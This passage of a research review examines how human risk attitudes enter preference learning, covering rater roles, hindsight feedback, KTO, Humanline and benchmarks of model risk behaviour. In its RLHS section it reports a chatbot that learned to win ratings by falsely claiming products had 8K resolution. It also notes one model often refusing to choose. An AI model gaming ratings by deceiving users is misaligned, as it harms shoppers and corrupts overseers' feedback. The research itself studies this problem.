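3. Multiply the probability of every candidate that favours the chosen portfolio by 0.55 and that of every other candidate by 0.45, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

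The update does not depend on how strongly a candidate rule favours a portfolio, so the method works without a value for β. It requires only that the person's probability of choosing the option they really prefer exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Liu and colleagues prove that, if this holds and the right rule is on the list, the probability assigned to that rule approaches 1 roughly exponentially with the number of questions.

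The margin determines how long this takes. Suppose someone picks their preferred option 60% of the time, and the right rule and a rival disagree on every question about which option that is. Each answer then adds 0.04 on average to the log odds in favour of the right rule, so after 100 questions the odds are typically about 55 to 1. With someone who picks their preferred option 90% of the time, reaching those odds would take 25 questions.

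Liu and colleagues tested the method with 19 candidate rules and portfolios based on the past returns of 100 large American companies. The method gave a good estimate of the right rule within about 100 questions, even for simulated people who picked their preferred option only 60% of the time. When the right rule was not on the list, the method selected a similar one. For example, it selected the average over the worst 10% of cases for a person who averaged over the worst 5%. This difference may be acceptable for an investment portfolio, but it could matter for an agent whose worst failures are rare.

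No real people took part, and 100 comparisons of loss tables would tire most users. The method also assumes that the value of each outcome is known. Its rules treat every dollar as equally valuable, so it could only model the caution of someone with a square-root utility as a reweighting of probabilities.

The requirement that people usually pick what they prefer is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It holds for someone who is tired or distracted, but not for someone who misjudges small probabilities in the same direction every time. In that case, the method would assign near certainty to a rule that the person might reject after seeing the mirrors of the same portfolios.

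## Whether the problem arises in training language models

Most of the errors described so far arise when people choose between options with uncertain results. People who rate language models' answers seldom face such a choice explicitly. They usually see two finished answers to a prompt and pick the better one, without knowing how likely either answer is to be wrong or what would happen if someone acted on it.

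Rating still involves risk, because a rater often has to guess whether an answer is correct. Suppose one answer to a medical question gives a drug dose, and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A rater who cannot check the dose is choosing between a gamble and a safe option. If the rater prefers the second answer, a Boltzmann learner cannot determine whether the rater disliked the gamble, thought the dose was probably wrong or was following a guideline.

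The choice is closest to a lottery when a person approves an agent's plan, such as running a command that will probably tidy a database but might delete part of it. If the approval request states the odds and the possible damage, the approver faces the same kind of choice as the judge in the crash example, and a learner can misread the approval in the same ways. If it doesn't, the approval also depends on the approver's guess about the odds.

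### Whose attitude a rating expresses

A rating might not express the rater's own attitude to risk. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence about facts or community views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

How to treat a cautious rating depends on the rater's role. If a company's guidelines tell raters to mark down reckless advice, their ratings reflect the company's caution, and correcting for the raters' psychology would distort them. If the company wants evidence about whether a plan is safe, a rater who exaggerates a small risk is making an error. If raters represent the public, their caution may deserve weight even when the designers disagree.

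The wording of the question can favour one role for raters over another. Coyne contrasts asking raters which answer best fits company policy with asking them, as representatives of the community, how they would weigh helpfulness against harm. Quality checks that test raters against the company's own reference answers may also remove those who weigh risks differently.

A single overall preference combines a rater's estimate of how likely the dose is to be wrong with how much caution the rater wants. Coyne recommends asking about these separately. A developer could put the first question to raters with medical knowledge and the second to a representative group.

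### Feedback before and after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters judge advice before knowing how it turned out. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the rater and simulated the consequences.

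A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and 1 for buying the cheapest product with it. Products that had the feature but cost more scored less than 1. When the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the shoppers' average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that products had 8K resolution when none did.

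In the alternative method, hindsight simulation, the rater learns whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
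| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings were almost identical until participants learned the results. They judged simulated purchases and spent no money of their own, but the difference in scores does not depend on how strongly they felt about a bad purchase.

The shoppers had not knowingly accepted a high risk. Suppose a risk-neutral shopper believes that the cheapest promising product has a 90% chance of being suitable. Given that belief, buying it has an expected score of 0.8. If the true chance is 30%, the average score is −0.4. A learner that assumes the shopper knew the true odds would infer that an unsuitable purchase hardly bothers them. Correcting for loss aversion or probability weighting would not remove this error, because it comes from a false belief that the chatbot created.

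Hindsight feedback has its own weakness when failures are rare. Agent B from the earlier example usually saves more time than agent A but occasionally destroys a lot of work. If raters compare one finished run of each, B wins 99 times out of 100. A Bradley–Terry learner with β = 1 then gives B a reward 4.6 higher than A's, although both save an hour on average. The comparisons record how often B fails but not how much damage it does. To capture the damage, raters would have to state how much better one result is than the other, or compare summaries of many runs.

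### KTO: a value function for training

Some training methods for language models already borrow from prospect theory. The best known is KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It needs only a mark of "good" or "bad" for each answer, not a comparison between two. For each answer, KTO calculates

r = ln(the answer's probability now / its probability before training)

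A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z is the average r of the answers that the model would now write. It equals the KL divergence between the current model and the original one, and KTO estimates it roughly from small batches of answers. The value of an answer is

v = λ_D × σ(k(r − z)) for a good answer

v = λ_U × σ(k(z − r)) for a bad answer

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is an S-shaped curve, k sets how quickly it flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value.

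As in prospect theory, the curve is steepest at the reference point. With k = 0.1 and a weight of 1, raising a good answer's r from z to z + 10 adds 0.23 to the value, while raising it from z + 30 to z + 40 adds only 0.03.

However, the gains and losses in this formula are changes in the probability of an answer, not benefits or harms to a user. Ethayarajh and colleagues also leave out probability weighting, because people do not see all the answers a model might give.

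The weights on good answers (λ_D) and bad answers (λ_U) also don't come from measurements of raters. Both are 1 by default. When there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, the recommended λ_D is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U, so good answers count at least as much as bad ones, whereas loss aversion would give bad answers more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this range because it gave the best benchmark results, and they suggest that bad answers may deserve more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output.

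They compared several versions on a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
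| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The S-shaped curve clearly helps, but the results are not evidence about human risk attitudes. An AI system graded the answers in this training set, and a setting close to published estimates of human loss aversion did much worse than weighting gains and losses equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a more technical explanation for the method's success. The curve flattens at both ends, so training largely ignores answers already far from the reference point, some of which are mislabeled.

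They also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all choices between those answers unchanged. But if the reference point stays fixed, the addition can turn losses into gains. A learner therefore cannot tell from ordinary comparisons whether a rater sees two answers as gains or losses, which it would need to know to measure loss aversion.

### Humanline: adding probability weighting

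Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add the probability weighting that KTO omits. Training on answers the model has just written is much slower than training on a fixed collection, but it usually works better. They suggest this is because newly written answers better match people's impression of what the model is likely to say.

"Humanline: Online Alignment as Perceptual Loss" assumes that people distort the probabilities of a language model's outputs as they distort the odds of winning money, so that extreme outcomes seem too likely and typical ones too unlikely. It then derives a way to select words from existing answers that imitates this distortion. In a limiting case, the selection reduces to clipping, which caps how much a change in one word's probability can affect training. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, already used clipping to keep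 training stable.

The method makes two changes to an existing training procedure such as DPO, KTO or GRPO:

1. Every few steps, it replaces the model used for comparison with the previous version of the model in training.
2. For each word, it divides the current model's probability by the comparison model's and keeps the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

On instruction-following tasks, a Llama 3 model trained on fresh answers had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times that of one trained on a fixed collection of answers. The Humanline changes removed this gap while using the same fixed collection. With GRPO, training this way was more than six times faster than training on fresh answers. Results still depended on the quality of the collection, and were worse with answers to which the original model assigned very low probability.

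In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues collected new answers once every 64 training steps instead of at every step. A model trained with the Humanline version still solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as with standard training. A program checked the answers, so no rater's attitude to risk could have affected the result.

Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison model, a step that reflects a moving reference point. Clipping, the part based on probability weighting, closed the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues chose the clipping limits based on performance, and they acknowledge that distortions measured with money may not carry over to language model outputs.

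KTO and Humanline show that a loss function shaped like prospect theory can train a model well. Neither method measures raters' risk attitudes or corrects for them. If two groups of raters gave the same feedback, either method would treat it identically, even if one group had a loss aversion of 1.3 and the other had 2.1.

### The risk attitudes of trained models

If raters' risk attitudes affected training, they might show up in how models choose between lotteries. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, all six scored close to the human average, with or without instruction tuning (training to follow requests).

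The prompt had a much larger effect. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 14.7 when told to act as a cautious person and 42.2 when told to act as an aggressive one. The version without instruction tuning scored 27.8, 21.4 and 31.2 with the same three prompts.

Wang and colleagues then fitted utility functions to the models' choices between lotteries and used them to predict new choices. The predictions were right 94% of the time for the instruction-tuned Llama model and 70% for the version without this training. For two Qwen models, the figures were 83% and 75%. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make choices more consistent.

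The paper also concludes that models "aligned" through human feedback fit utility functions poorly. That comparison is weak, because one of these models is specialised in mathematics and the other was trained to imitate a reasoning model, so they differ from the models they are compared with in much more than human feedback.

A further experiment shows that preference training can change a model's risk attitude. Wang and colleagues used formulas, including a version of prospect theory with a loss aversion of 2.25, to choose between lotteries, and trained language models on these choices with DPO. The models then matched the formulas on 85% to 98% of new questions. The effect was strongest for financial risks and much smaller for health, ethical and social ones. The training data consisted entirely of lotteries, so the result does not show that ratings of ordinary answers would have the same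 effect.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether instructions could undo the caution that they had traced to alignment training. They told models to be risk-loving or risk-averse and asked them hypothetical investment questions 100 times. They conclude that instructions do not easily override the extra caution. This seems at odds with the large effect of prompts on the instruction-tuned Llama model. The studies used different models and questions, so the result may not generalize.

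#### Patterns that depend on the story

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and o3, in 2,550 decisions. Each scenario offered a choice between a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same average. Another version described the points as losses prevented.

Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when they face losses. In a sports scenario, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. The pattern reversed in a career scenario, where they chose the safe option 87% of the time when facing decline and 42% of the time when facing an opportunity. In a business merger scenario, the prospect of loss made almost no difference.

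The sports result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team in the loss version was 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach in that position has good reason to gamble, whether or not the coach weighs losses more heavily than gains. The results also depended on the language of the prompt. In a border dispute, the share choosing to negotiate differed by 42 percentage points between the gain and loss versions in English, but by only 15 in French.

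Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problems in mathematical notation, and the framing effects disappeared. But o3's reasoning took a linear value function as given, which already implies risk neutrality. When the models had to pick one option, they always took the sure gain. Since all the options had the same expected value, this shows that the models preferred certainty, but not how much expected value they would give up for it.

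#### Results from 2026

Newer models often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the highest. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people.

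Conversational models did not match people's choices especially closely either. The closest had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices, and these models responded more strongly than people to whether a lottery involved gains or losses. The experiment used only three basic pairs of lotteries, which resembled classic problems where people depart from expected value, so the low figure for people may not be typical.

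In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. For full-size OpenAI models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model that took the sure amount in a tie would have an estimate of about 9.5 tokens.

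Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and less consistent. Its estimate changed by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, which made no difference to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose, so the trend towards risk neutrality is not universal. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so their results do not show how these models treat rare events.

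Loss aversion also appears weak in recent models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates it at between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally. Most published averages for people are higher. Yet when a gamble's average payoff equaled the sure amount, most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of cases. As with GPT-4o and o3, this may just be how the models break ties.

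### Finding the source of a risk attitude

None of these measurements shows that raters passed their own risk attitudes to a model. OpenAI's successive models became more risk-neutral, and there is no obvious reason why raters would have done so too, which is evidence against raters being the main influence. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the change to models' growing use of expected-value calculations. Ge and colleagues similarly find that training in mathematical reasoning best explains the difference between their two groups of models.

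They also compared training stages of Olmo-3, an open model. Neither DPO nor later reinforcement learning shifted its risky choices systematically, and the first round of fine-tuning was the more likely source of change. This comparison is the closest existing test of the causal claim, but it did not vary who gave the feedback.

A company's written policy could affect a model without any raters, much as the written descriptions did in Dhoot and colleagues' character training. That training left the models' general knowledge almost unchanged. A developer whose guidelines call for caution might get a similar result from human ratings, AI ratings or examples written to fit them.

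Raters could also change a model's risk attitude without having one themselves, because uneven noise in their comparisons can bend the learned reward. To separate these explanations, researchers could train many copies of one model and change a single factor at a time:

| Possible source | What to change | Expected result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' attitudes | Use cautious or bold raters, with the same answers and instructions | The cautious group's copies take fewer risks |
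| Written policy | Add or remove guidance about risk | Copies follow the guidance, whoever rates |
| Raters' mistakes | Give raters more or less time | Copies differ although the raters' attitudes do not |
| Mathematical training | Add or omit it | Copies with it choose closer to the average |
| Pretraining text | Test the model before any further training | The attitude is already present |
| Prompt format | Change the wording, order or language of the test | The same copy changes its choices |

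The researchers would first measure each rater's risk attitude twice, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that some ratings reflect no stable opinion. Riskless mirrors of the lotteries would help separate caution from mistakes. The cautious and bold groups should also be similar in expertise and in what they value. Otherwise, a difference between their copies could be caused by something other than risk attitude.

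Each group needs several copies of the model because training runs vary. If copies trained on the same feedback differ in how often they take the safe option, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, seven copies per group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between groups. With only one copy per group, a 5-point difference could arise by chance.

The test should include both ordinary answers and agent plans. Cautious and bold raters may agree about which of two essays is better, and if they do, those ratings cannot teach the model their attitudes to risk. They are more likely to disagree about a command that saves three hours but has a 1% chance of deleting a week's work. Researchers could train some copies of the model on approvals from raters who were told the odds and others on approvals from raters who were not, then test all the copies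 on new tasks where files can actually be lost. If the copies trained by cautious raters behaved differently from those trained by bold raters only when the raters had been told the odds, that would suggest that raters' attitudes matter mainly when they know what they are risking.
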